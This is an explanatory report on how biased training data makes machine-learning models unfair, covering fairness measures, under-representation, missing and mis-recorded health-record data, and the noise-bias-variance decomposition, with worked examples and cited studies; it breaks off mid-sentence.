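# How biased training data produces unfair models: under-representation, correlation between group and outcome, and distribution shift

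## What makes a dataset biased and a model unfair?

Machine learning makes predictions from past cases. A program analyzes a set of examples, such as ten thousand old loan applications with a record of who repaid, and produces a model, in this case a rule that predicts whether a new applicant will repay. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models. A model can serve one group of people worse than another even though nobody intended it, and fairness researchers trace much of this problem to the examples. The data may include too few examples of a group, group membership may correlate with the outcome, or the people in the data may differ from the people the model is later used on.

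People usually call all of these problems "biased data", but the term isn't very helpful because the problems need different fixes. Telling them apart takes a little notation.

### A dataset as a sample

This report concerns supervised learning, in which a developer fits a function to examples that come with answers. Each example has inputs, written X (such as income, debts and occupation), and a target, written Y, which is the outcome the model should predict. Y might be 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who does not. The label is the value of Y recorded in the data, and it can be wrong.

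From n examples the training procedure picks a function f whose predictions, Ŷ = f(X), come close to the labels. "Close" needs a number, so the developer chooses a loss ℓ, which is large for a bad prediction and small for a good one. The procedure then searches for the f with the smallest mean loss over the training examples:

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation, counts every example equally, so a group with a twentieth of the examples gets a twentieth of the weight.

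Fairness research adds a third variable, the protected attribute A, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not lead to unequal treatment. People who share a value of A form a group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats the training data as samples from a joint distribution P(X, Y, A), which assigns a probability to every combination of inputs, outcome and group. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness, compares such a distribution to a fixed table in which each row describes a kind of person and has a weight. Real populations change, however, sometimes because of the predictions. For example, a school that learns which pupils are likely to drop out may step in and keep them.

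The joint distribution splits into three factors:

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | Y, A)

The first factor gives the size of each group. The second gives each group's base rate, the fraction of its members whose target is positive. The third gives the distribution of inputs for each combination of group and outcome, such as the symptoms that sick women report and those that sick men report.

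Removing the protected attribute A from the inputs does not remove its correlations with the other inputs. When Barocas and his co-authors wrote, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals little about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals that together can predict it well. An input, or a combination of inputs, that predicts the protected attribute is a proxy for it.

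### Four measures on one table

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag people who have a certain disease. The hospital serves two groups of 500 people, and 100 people in each group have the disease.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people the model flags | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Healthy people the model flags | 20 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| All people the model flags | 110 of 500 (22%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
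| Correct predictions | 470 of 500 (94%) | 430 of 500 (86%) |

The model flags 22% of each group, so it satisfies **demographic parity**, the requirement that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) equal P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Hardt and colleagues object that the criterion lets a decision-maker accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the percentages match. They note that this can happen naturally when there is little training data on one group. They also object that a perfect model fails the criterion when base rates differ. If only 50 people in group 1 were sick, for example, a model that made no mistakes would flag 20% of group 0 and 10% of group 1.

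The **equal opportunity gap** is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), which is the fraction of truly positive people whom the model predicts to be positive. This rate matters most to a sick person because it is their chance of being detected. It is 90% in group 0 and 70% in group 1, a gap of 20 percentage points.

**Equalised odds** requires equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), as well as equal true positive rates, so that prediction and group are independent once the true outcome is known. The false positive rates in the table are 5% and 10%, a gap of 5 points. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) averages the gaps in the two rates, which gives 12.5 points here.

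The **accuracy gap** is the difference between the groups' shares of correct predictions, P(Ŷ = Y | A = a), and is 8 points. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) link equal accuracy to the case where a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, which is rarely true of a serious disease. A useless model can also have high accuracy. One that flagged nobody in group 1 would still be right about 80% of the group, but would miss every sick person in it.

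Which error harms a person depends on which outcome counts as "positive". In hiring, it is usually the outcome the person wants, so a false negative is a lost opportunity. When a model predicts loan default, the positive outcome is default, so a false positive harms the applicant.

A gap in error rates between groups does not prove that anything is wrong with the data. Barocas and colleagues explain that even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ. If both kinds of error are equally bad, that predictor flags a person whenever P(Y = 1 | X = x) exceeds one half. When a disease is rarer in one group and the inputs reveal group membership, the same symptoms imply a lower probability of disease in that group, so a larger share of its sick members fall below the threshold. They still think error rates are worth measuring, because the rates show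 who is harmed by the mistakes and give the decision-maker a reason to collect better data.

A model cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Mitchell and colleagues review proofs that, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot both meet equalised odds and produce scores that correspond to the same actual risk in every group. Anyone who calls a model unfair therefore has to say which measure they are using.

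### Three sources in the data

With the notation in place, the three sources are short to state:

- **Few examples.** The number of training examples with A = a is small.
- **Correlation between group and outcome.** P(Y | A) differs from P(Y), so knowing someone's group helps to predict the outcome.
- **Distribution shift.** The training distribution P_train(X, Y, A) differs from P_use(X, Y, A), the distribution the model meets in use. Any of the three factors can be the one that changes.

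Under-representation, correlation between group and outcome, and distribution shift can overlap. For example, "under-representation" can mean that a group has too few examples to learn from, or that its training share (its fraction of the data) is smaller than its population share (its fraction of the people the model will serve). Suppose a model will serve adults aged 18 to 40, 5% of whom are pregnant. A sample of 1,000 that matches this population contains 50 pregnant people, which may be too few to learn from even though there is no shift. If a group that makes up half the population also supplies 50 of the 1,000 examples, P_train(A = a) is 0.05 and P_use(A = a) is 0.5, which is a distribution shift.

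The difference affects how to fix the dataset. A proportional sample of a million people would include 50,000 who are pregnant, enough to end the scarcity. If the second group still made up 5% of a sample that size, it would also have plenty of examples, but its share of the sample would still not match its share of the population.

Suresh and Guttag (2019) make the same point formally in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. A divergence between the training distribution and the true one is selection bias in the traditional statistical sense, but a model can be less reliable for a small group even when that divergence is zero. The textbook's *Introduction* adds that having few examples hurts a minority only if its members differ from the majority in ways that matter for the prediction. Otherwise, examples of the majority would serve the minority just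 as well.

Leaving people out of a dataset can also create a false correlation between group and outcome. Sharma and colleagues model under-representation by keeping a fraction β_pos of a group's positive cases and a fraction β_neg of its negative ones. In the hospital table, group 1 has 100 sick and 400 healthy members. If half the sick people are missing from the records and all the healthy ones remain, the data contain 50 sick people and 400 healthy ones, so the group's base rate appears to be 11% instead of 20%. Group 0's rate is still 20%. The omission therefore reduces the number of examples, links group to disease in a way that the population does not, and creates a shift between training and use. If the two fractions were equal, group 1's base rate would stay the same and only its share of the data would fall.

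Statistical bias can accompany unfairness to a group, but either can occur without the other. In statistics, an estimator is a procedure for computing a quantity from a sample, and it is biased if its average result differs from the true value. The base rate of 11% is biased in this sense because records with the same omission would on average understate the true 20%, however many patients they covered. The *Introduction* gives the example of delivery estimates that are consistently a few hours too early. These are biased even if the error is the same for every customer, in which case no group has more reason to complain than another.

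The pregnant patients are the reverse case. If 20% of them have a disease, the rate in a random sample of 50 is an unbiased but noisy estimate of that figure, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. If the other 950 people had the same disease rate, the standard error for them would be 1.3 points.

Mitchell and colleagues divide "biased data" into two kinds. Statistical bias covers samples that do not represent the population and measurements that contain systematic error. Societal bias covers objectionable social arrangements that the data may record accurately. They argue that even a perfect measurement of crime would be free of bias only in the statistical sense, because crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime. Collecting a better sample therefore cannot resolve an objection about societal bias.

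### When more data helps and when it does not

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the records contain too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. In the second, a co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians builds a model to predict from a résumé whether a candidate is suitable, using human assessors' ratings as the label. The model classifies women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the results do not change.

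To explain the contrast, they divide the making of a dataset into steps. Step s selects people from the population, and step t turns the true target into a label, here suitability into an assessor's rating. Collecting more data changes s but not t. The heart-attack model had a fault in s, while the hiring model had a fault in t called label bias, meaning that the recorded outcomes were wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. Adding a thousand women rated by the same assessors would make the estimate of P(rating | résumé) more exact but add no information about P(suitability | résumé). Anyone who tries to fix unfairness with a bigger sample is therefore assuming that the measurements are sound.

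The 2019 version of the framework listed six sources of harm, and the 2021 version lists seven. The first three arise in the data. *Historical bias* occurs when the data accurately describe a world that is itself unequal. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would show almost only men. Collecting more data from the same world would not change this, but a developer can deliberately over-sample some cases so that the data no longer mirror that world.

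*Representation bias* covers both having few examples of a group and much of distribution shift. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways it arises: the developer samples a different population from the one the model will serve (such as Boston's for a model meant for Indianapolis), the right population includes a small group that supplies few examples, or the sampling reaches some people more easily than others.

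*Measurement bias* arises when a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the real one, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. If inspectors visit one factory more often than another, they will record more errors there, even if the quality of the work is the same.

A correlation between group and outcome can belong to more than one category in this list. It is historical bias if the groups' base rates really differ, and measurement bias if only the recording of outcomes differs. Faulty sampling can also produce it, as the hospital example showed.

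The other four sources enter after someone has collected the training data:

- *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things, as when a line that looks like a threat on social media is a lyric by a local rapper.
- *Learning bias* comes from training choices that widen an existing gap. Shrinking a model to save memory, for example, tends to preserve the common patterns at the expense of the rare ones.
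- *Evaluation bias* comes from test data that do not represent the people the model will serve, so that its failures on some of them go unnoticed.
- *Deployment bias* comes from using a model for something other than its purpose, as when a court takes a score built to predict reoffending and uses it to help set the length of a sentence.

Suresh and Guttag do not present their seven sources of harm as mutually exclusive, and the same medical dataset can have more than one. Records of an infectious disease may cover only the patients who seemed ill enough to send for further tests, which is a sampling problem. The records also contain diagnoses, which stand in for the disease itself, so if doctors miss the disease more often in one group, there is a measurement problem too.

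## How do patients go missing from health records, or get recorded wrongly?

An electronic health record is a hospital's or clinic's file on a patient, with diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and staff notes. Staff keep it to treat the patient, so its contents depend on how often the patient came in, which tests doctors ordered and what staff typed. Developers still train many medical models on these records because they cover so many people.

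Gianfrancesco, Tamang and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms Using Electronic Health Record Data*, describe three ways health records can make a model work worse for some patients: data can be missing, a group can be too small, or entries can be wrong. Their article is a four-page commentary in a medical journal, based on other people's studies rather than a new experiment. Most of the chains of events they describe are possibilities, not observations. They focus mainly on clinical decision support, which is software that gives doctors alerts or suggests treatments.

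### Missing visits, tests and people

Poorer people, immigrants and people with psychosocial problems are more likely to get their care from several institutions, according to studies that Gianfrancesco and colleagues cite. Each institution then holds only part of a patient's history.

Suppose a tool flags a patient for early diabetes treatment once a health system has recorded three visits with the code for that disease. A patient who makes one such visit to each of three systems may be just as ill as a patient who makes all three to the same system, but the tool won't flag the first patient because each system has recorded only one visit. If patients with three visits chose among three systems at random each time, all three visits would fall in the same system only one time in nine (3 × (1/3)³), and the tool would miss the other eight-ninths of patients.

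If developers use the same rule to label their training data, they will label the patient with scattered visits as not having diabetes. The model then learns to treat people with sparse records as healthy.

Poorer patients may also receive fewer diagnostic tests and fewer drugs for chronic disease, so their records may not contain enough information to meet a tool's definition of the disease until it becomes severe. The group's recorded cases can then be mostly severe ones, which distorts any estimate of its risk. A developer who keeps only complete records to avoid this problem may exclude a large part of the population.

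Information about group membership is often missing too. Gianfrancesco and colleagues report that most commercial insurance plans in the United States lacked at least half of their data on members' ethnicity and main spoken and written language. Only a third had complete or partly complete data on race. These figures come from insurers' files. Gianfrancesco and colleagues infer that health records have similar gaps, which is plausible, but they don't test it. Without data on group membership, nobody can calculate a model's error rates by group.

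Researchers often ignored such gaps. The commentary cites a 2017 review in which only 54% of studies that built prediction models from health records accounted for missing data. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49 of the 107 tools in that review did not. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) cites a review in which 65% of machine-learning papers on clinical uses mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% stated their assumptions about it.

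### Small groups and "underestimation"

Gianfrancesco and colleagues use "underestimation" to describe what happens when a model has too few cases of some kind to learn from. It falls back on the average trend, because fitting those few cases closely would mean fitting noise. A patient from a small group therefore gets a prediction based mostly on other people, which isn't necessarily too low. Gianfrancesco and colleagues add that hospitals may offer decision support only for their largest groups, so only those groups' care would improve.

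Genetic testing laboratories told some patients of African or unspecified ancestry that they carried disease-causing variants that were actually benign. Laboratories judge a variant partly by how common it is among healthy people, since a common one is unlikely to be very harmful. When the healthy comparison group includes hardly anyone of African descent, a variant common among them looks rare and so suspicious. Simulations in the study that reported these errors showed that including African Americans in the comparison group could have prevented them.

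A control group needs relatively few people of African ancestry to have a good chance of including a harmless variant found only among them. Suppose 2% of healthy people of African ancestry, and nobody else, carry such a variant. A control group without any of these people will never contain it, however large the group is, but one that includes 100 of them will contain it with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

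In another of the commentary's examples, which is harder to classify, researchers compared health records by ethnicity and found fewer links between diseases among Hispanic and Latino patients than among African Americans or patients of European ancestry. This would imply that the Hispanic and Latino patients were less ill. But language barriers or poor access to care could produce the same pattern, because undiagnosed diseases can't be linked to others in the records. Adding records from more patients like these would not show which explanation is right, so the problem looks more like missing data than a shortage of examples.

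### Wrong entries

Some patients' records contain errors because of where they get care. Gianfrancesco and colleagues suggest that poorer patients more often go to teaching clinics, where documentation or clinical reasoning may be less accurate, and that uninsured patients may more often receive substandard care. Doctors' unconscious biases can also affect which diagnoses they record.

The commentary notes that women may be less likely than men to receive cholesterol-lowering drugs and hospital procedures for heart disease, although they are more likely to arrive with high blood pressure and heart failure. The records then associate these treatments with men. A tool trained on them might suggest the treatments only for men and overstate men's probability of heart disease relative to women's. The tool would be wrong even if every prescription were recorded accurately, because prescriptions,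 like health spending, are a poor measure of need. Adding records of more women treated in the same way would not help, just as more data from the same biased assessors would not help the hiring model.

Instruments, like doctors, can make errors. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood. The devices are less accurate on darker skin, and Black patients were more likely than white patients with the same reading to have dangerously low oxygen that the device missed. A model trained on these readings can therefore receive the same number for two patients whose oxygen levels differ.

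Some recording errors are not specific to one group. The same review describes two widely used record systems that assigned different codes to 13 of 27 types of uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. A model trained on both systems would get inconsistent data, but this would be unfair to a group only if the two systems served different kinds of people or if the errors affected some groups' predictions more.

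### What the commentary recommends

Gianfrancesco and colleagues do not sort their advice by the three routes. Matched to them, the parts that concern data look like this:

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Identify the target population and choose training and test data to suit it | Missing patients, small groups |
| Build and test models in socioeconomically diverse health systems | Missing patients, small groups |
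| Add larger outside datasets with more diverse patients | Missing data, small groups |
| Record race, ethnicity, language and social circumstances | Missing data |
| Use statistical methods designed for missing data | Missing data |
| Check that the data include enough people of each race, and enough whose care was interrupted | Missing patients, small groups |
| Use algorithms designed for few cases and many controls | Small groups |
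| Build systems that find wrong diagnoses and faulty documentation | Wrong entries |
| Test for discrimination at every stage and keep monitoring the output | All three |

The commentary's advice on wrong entries is its least detailed. It includes the hope that future record systems will rank the quality of doctors' notes, and the commentary says that the effects of measurement error on machine learning need more study. It also says that outside data is limited because no hospital's files include people who do not seek care.

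The remaining recommendations concern how people use models. Doctors, statisticians and computer scientists should work together, run follow-up studies, and judge a tool by whether patients do better rather than by its accuracy alone. In intensive care, for example, a family meeting strongly predicts death, but cancelling the meeting would not prevent it.

### How much is missing, and for whom?

Perets and colleagues searched for evidence published between 2016 and 2023 and kept 116 studies. They sorted these into six sources of bias: clinical trials, missing or badly logged data, clinicians' implicit bias, referral and admission, disparities in diagnosis or risk, and devices and algorithms. They rejected 45 papers that showed a difference between groups without evidence that bias had caused it. Such a difference is not necessarily an error in the records, since a disease may be more common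 in one group.

The same caution applies to counts of missing tests. Jeanselme and colleagues examined 36,296 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. On the first day, staff placed an average of 5.24 orders for laboratory tests for Black patients and 5.86 for others, 5.54 for women and 6.03 for men, and 5.67 for publicly insured patients and 6.11 for privately insured ones. These averages do not adjust for how ill each group was, and sicker patients get more tests. Patients who died within about a week had an average of 7.57 orders, compared with 5.68 for those who survived.

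Pradhan and colleagues did adjust for severity, other illnesses and several other factors. They studied 15,601 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a later version of the database, and looked at who received a test for lactate, which helps to diagnose septic shock. Black patients had slightly higher odds than white patients of being tested on the first day (an odds ratio of 1.19), and the frequency of testing over the whole stay did not differ significantly by race or by proficiency in English. Women were tested about 6% less often than men. We can learn little about chronic disease or outpatient care from one test in one emergency, and the researchers trained no model, but the study is a counterexample to the assumption that records always contain less data for minorities.

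Patients with no recorded race are a more consistent concern. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) evaluates a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. Most inputs were missing for fewer than 5% of patients overall, but for 17% of patients of unknown race. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* (2026) reports that children with a missing race or ethnicity differed significantly from the rest. An audit that compares only the named racial groups leaves these patients out.

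### Does the missing information change the predictions?

Teeple, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, using a version of TriageGO, a tool that helps emergency departments decide who needs care first. Its inputs include a "problem list" of the patient's known conditions. If heart failure is not on the list, the model receives a zero, whether the patient doesn't have the condition or nobody recorded it.

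The researchers used records of 61,782 visits to Johns Hopkins Hospital by Black and non-Hispanic white patients. They trained the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest, once with the problem lists from arrival and once with the lists from the end of the visit, when staff had added more conditions. With the fuller lists, the share of hospital admissions the model missed fell from 42% to 27% for Black patients and from 39% to 23% for white patients. False alarms rose from 20% to 23% for Black patients and from 26% to 32% for white patients.

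They also measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 0.77 to 0.83 for Black patients and from 0.74 to 0.80 for white patients. Missing entries therefore made the predictions much worse, but they did not explain a large racial gap.

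The experiment has two weaknesses. First, some conditions on the final lists may have developed after arrival, although the results held when the researchers left out changes to sepsis and acute kidney injury, the most likely examples. Second, about 36% of visits in each group began with an empty list, but 24% of Black patients' visits still ended with one, compared with 20% of white patients'. The experiment understates how much missing entries disadvantage Black patients if staff updated their lists less often, but not if those patients, who were younger on average, had fewer conditions to record.

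Getzen and Long instead deleted entries from real records, in patterns meant to imitate different levels of access to care. They removed related entries together, such as a diabetes diagnosis and the insulin that goes with it. Deleting entries one at a time leaves clues to the missing ones, which makes the loss look milder than it is. They told Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the deletions harmed predictions more for Black patients, with strong disparities for diabetes and high blood pressure. The size of the effect depends on how realistic their deletions were, whereas Teeple and colleagues used entries that staff had actually added later.

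Income may matter more than race in some settings. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026) summarises a study by Juhn and colleagues of models that predict asthma attacks. Relevant records were missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off ones. The balanced error rate, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter. The review attributes this only partly to the missing records, and a correlation between incomplete records and inaccurate predictions could not support a stronger claim.

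Models can also perform better for underserved patients than for others. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four kinds of model to recognise newly obese children at a Philadelphia hospital from their diagnoses and demographic details. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.79 for Black children and 0.74 to 0.76 for white children. It was also higher for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for others. The researchers suggest that the most useful diagnoses were more common in these groups. Asthma at an earlier visit was among the strongest predictors, and Black children were 25% of the sample but 49% of those with that diagnosis.

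Those scores describe children with fairly complete files, so they don't show how well the model works for children whose weight was not recorded. The researchers began with 49,694 matched pairs of obese and non-obese children, but only 4,843 pairs remained once they required a suitable weight measurement for both children at two visits. Even within the final sample, the AUC was lowest for children of unknown race, at 0.72 to 0.73.

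In *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning* (Hochheiser, Klug and colleagues, 2025), five teams spent two days looking for bias in the data behind a score that predicts how ill intensive-care patients are. Three teams examined missing data and two listed it as a concern, but no team found a clear case of bias. Only one team ran statistical tests, so this is weak evidence that the score is fair.

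### When is a gap harmless?

Statisticians distinguish between data missing completely at random, data whose absence depends only on recorded information, and data whose absence depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. Even gaps that are far from random don't always harm a group.

Let R = 1 mean that a patient's record is complete enough to use for training. A developer who keeps only complete records learns P(Y | X, R = 1) instead of P(Y | X). Bayes' rule relates the two:

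P(Y | X, R = 1) = P(Y | X) · P(R = 1 | X, Y) / P(R = 1 | X)

If completeness depends on the inputs, but not on the outcome among patients with the same inputs, the last two terms cancel and the developer learns the right relationship. Half of a poor district's records could then be missing, and the only loss would be a smaller sample. If sick people are more likely to be missing than healthy people with the same inputs, the terms do not cancel, and the model understates the risk. Perets and colleagues cite a real case in which patients with ovarian cancer who had missing data had poorer survival, so an analysis of only the complete records would overestimate survival.

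A missing test result can even help a model, because doctors often skip a test when the patient seems well, and the model can treat the gap as a sign of health. In the MIMIC-III data, Jeanselme and colleagues raised a model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.79 by adding inputs marking which results were missing. This works only while the reason for the gap stays the same. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that starts to judge nurses by whether they tick a box for each routine check. An empty box no longer carries the same information once everyone ticks it.

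A missing test result can mislead a model if the reason it is missing differs between groups. Suppose 1,000 patients have no result for a blood test. In 900 of them, all from group 0, the doctor saw no need for the test, and 5% have the disease. The other 100, all from group 1, could not reach a laboratory, and 20% have the disease. If the model's only input is that the result is missing, it assigns everyone the average risk, (45 + 20) / 1,000, or 6.5%. A clinic that calls back patients whose risk is above 10% then calls back nobody, and a patient in group 1 is four times as likely as one in group 0 to have the disease and be missed.

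Jeanselme and colleagues describe three reasons why patterns of missing data may differ between groups. People in some groups may lack access to tests. Guidelines may recommend a test only for symptoms typical of the group that researchers studied most, such as men in the case of heart disease. Doctors may also record a result only when they expect it to be abnormal, and their expectations may differ by group.

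Developers usually fill the blanks with estimates, a step called imputation. A simple method inserts the median value for all patients, while a more elaborate one predicts each missing value from the patient's other results. In simulations with one minority patient for every hundred others, Jeanselme and colleagues found that adding group membership to that prediction helped the minority when values were missing because of poor access to care, and hurt it when they were missing because of ill-fitting guidelines. With the real intensive-care data, overall AUC was almost the same with group membership (0.738) as without it (0.742). Yet when the researchers imagined giving extra care to the 30% of patients at highest predicted risk, adding group membership halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in missed high-risk cases between them and everyone else.

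A later version of the paper proves that it is impossible to tell from the observed data alone which of two common methods is better for a group, because the answer depends on why the values are missing. Deleting incomplete records is not reliably safer. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) summarises a comparison on six datasets in which deletion produced fairer but less accurate models than imputation, with fairness measured only by demographic parity. Jeanselme and colleagues cite other studies in which filling in the mean was fairer than deletion. They advise finding out why the values are missing, trying several methods and comparing the resulting errors for each group.

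None of these methods helps with a patient who has no record. In the Johns Hopkins data, 15.1% of Black patients and 12.6% of white patients left the emergency department before anyone saw them, so their files lack whatever a doctor would have found.

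## Why does a model make more errors on a group it has seen little of?

A model can make more errors on a small group even when every record is complete and correct. One reason is that a pattern estimated from 50 people varies more from sample to sample than one estimated from 950. The other is that where two groups differ, a single model fitted to minimize average loss mostly follows the larger group's pattern.

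Suppose 20% of pregnant adults and 20% of other adults have a disease, and a clinic estimates each group's risk from the earlier sample of 1,000 adults, 50 of whom are pregnant. The clinic calls in any group whose estimated risk is above 15%, so it should call in both. But in 19% of random samples, seven or fewer of the 50 pregnant adults will have the disease by chance, so their estimated risk will be 14% or less and the clinic won't call them in. It will almost never make that mistake with the other 950. Both estimates are right on average, but the one based on 50 people varies more from sample to sample.

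For the effect of compromise, suppose that Y equals X in group 0 and 2X in group 1, and that the mean of X² is 1 in both. A model that must use one slope b for everyone has a mean squared error of (b − 1)² in group 0 and (b − 2)² in group 1. If group 1 supplies 5% of the examples, average-loss training minimises

0.95 · (b − 1)² + 0.05 · (b − 2)²

which gives b = 1.05. The error is then 0.0025 in group 0 and 0.9025 in group 1, or 361 times as large. A million more examples in the same proportions would produce the same slope.

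Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyse linear models of this kind with many inputs. The best shared model is again a compromise between the two groups' own best models, and how close it is to each depends on how heavily each group's errors are weighted. Developers cannot always avoid this compromise by building a separate model for each group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and lawyers commonly read it as ruling out separate models.

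### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

If we trained the same kind of model on many random datasets of the same size, the average of their predictions for a person with given inputs would be the *main prediction*. The *optimal prediction* is the best one anybody could make from those inputs. With squared error, the three parts are as follows, each averaged over the members of the group.

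| Part | Definition | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Squared distance from the optimal prediction to the true outcome | Better or additional inputs |
| Bias | Squared distance from the main prediction to the optimal one | A more flexible kind of model |
| Variance | Squared distance from each model's prediction to the main one | More examples of the group |

"Bias" here means a systematic error of the training procedure, a narrower idea than "biased data". Group 1's error of 0.9025 in the slope example is all bias, because the example has no noise and unlimited data would remove any variance. The clinic's mistakes about pregnant patients came from variance.

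Training on more examples cannot reduce noise. If a pulse oximeter gives the same reading for two patients whose oxygen levels differ, a model with no other input must give both the same prediction, however many readings it trained on. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes the traditional view that bias and variance can be reduced but noise cannot. Chen and colleagues instead treat noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so a developer can reduce it by measuring some of them.

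The gap in error between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of the differences in their noise, bias and variance. These differences can cancel, so a small gap does not prove that the model has learned both groups equally well. The same decomposition works for the share of wrong predictions and for false positive and false negative rates, except that variance lowers the error where the main prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from that prediction gets the right answer.

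Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only if it has new information or more bias or variance than the optimal predictor. Without new information, closing the gap means making predictions for some people less accurate than they could be. They argue that this is hard to justify in medicine, and that developers should first find out whether more data would help.

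A more flexible model can reduce bias but increase variance. If the two slopes were 1 and 1.1, the shared slope would be 1.005 and would give group 1 an error of only 0.009. If Y also had random scatter with a variance of 1, group 1 would need roughly a hundred examples of its own before a separate slope predicted better than the shared one. In preliminary tests on real data, Chen and colleagues found that separate models increased the error rates of both groups, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

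A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on random parts of the data, but noise and bias are hard to tell apart when there are many inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore plot each group's error against the number of training examples and extend the curve. The curve levels off at the noise plus whatever bias would remain with unlimited data, though they warn that estimates of this level are often inaccurate. If two models use the same inputs, their noise is the same, so any difference between their error gaps across groups must come from bias and variance.

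*FairTree* (2026), which presents an auditing method, uses "variance" for the spread of a model's errors within a group, and treats a wide spread as a sign that the model has learned the group less well. An auditor can measure this spread from a single trained model, but the spread includes noise, so a group whose outcomes are hard to predict will have a wide spread even if the model predicts them as well as the inputs allow.

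### Three case studies

In their first case study, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used the Adult dataset of 32,561 United States census records and left sex out of the inputs. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The gap between these false negative rates shrank by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. By fitting curves to the results, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

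More data would do little about false positives. The model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, and the curves implied that a gap of about 8 points would remain even with more data. About 30% of the men had high incomes, compared with 10% of the women, and such differences in base rates usually lead to unequal error rates. One method estimated the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Although women were only a third of the dataset, the model made fewer errors on them overall.

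The researchers then looked for the subgroups in which the false negative rates of men and women differed most. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other jobs it missed more of both, 54.3% of the women and 46.1% of the men, but the gap was smaller. The gap may be wider among managers because the inputs explained men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, recording more precise job categories might help more than adding more people to the data.

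The second study used the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III to predict deaths in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they were about 3% of the sample and White patients were about 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates even though their death rates were similar (10.3% and 10.9%), so base rates alone could not explain the difference.

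The gaps were especially wide among patients with notes about cancer, where the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those in the "other" category. The learning curves suggested that more patients would not reduce these errors, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The exact figures are uncertain, because having few members of a group makes its error rate harder to measure as well as to reduce. The dataset contained 832 Hispanic patients, which leaves about 166 for a test set of 20%, and only some of those had cancer.

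The third study predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews covered books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The researchers then kept the number of training reviews of books by men at 1,939 and raised the number for books by women from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below that for books by men.

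This is the paper's clearest evidence that collecting more data on one group can close a gap. The extra reviews both reduced variance and gave women's books more weight in the average loss, so the result does not show which mechanism was responsible. The extrapolation is less convincing because the fitted curves flattened out at errors of 0.0011 and 0.0013, which would mean predicting ratings almost perfectly from the text. Readers can use much the same words about a book but rate it differently, so the true limits are probably higher, and they may differ between the two groups.

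All three studies take the recorded outcomes as correct, since Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside errors in the labels.

### How fast does the gap shrink?

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how a group's risk, meaning its expected loss on new cases, depends on the size and make-up of the training data:

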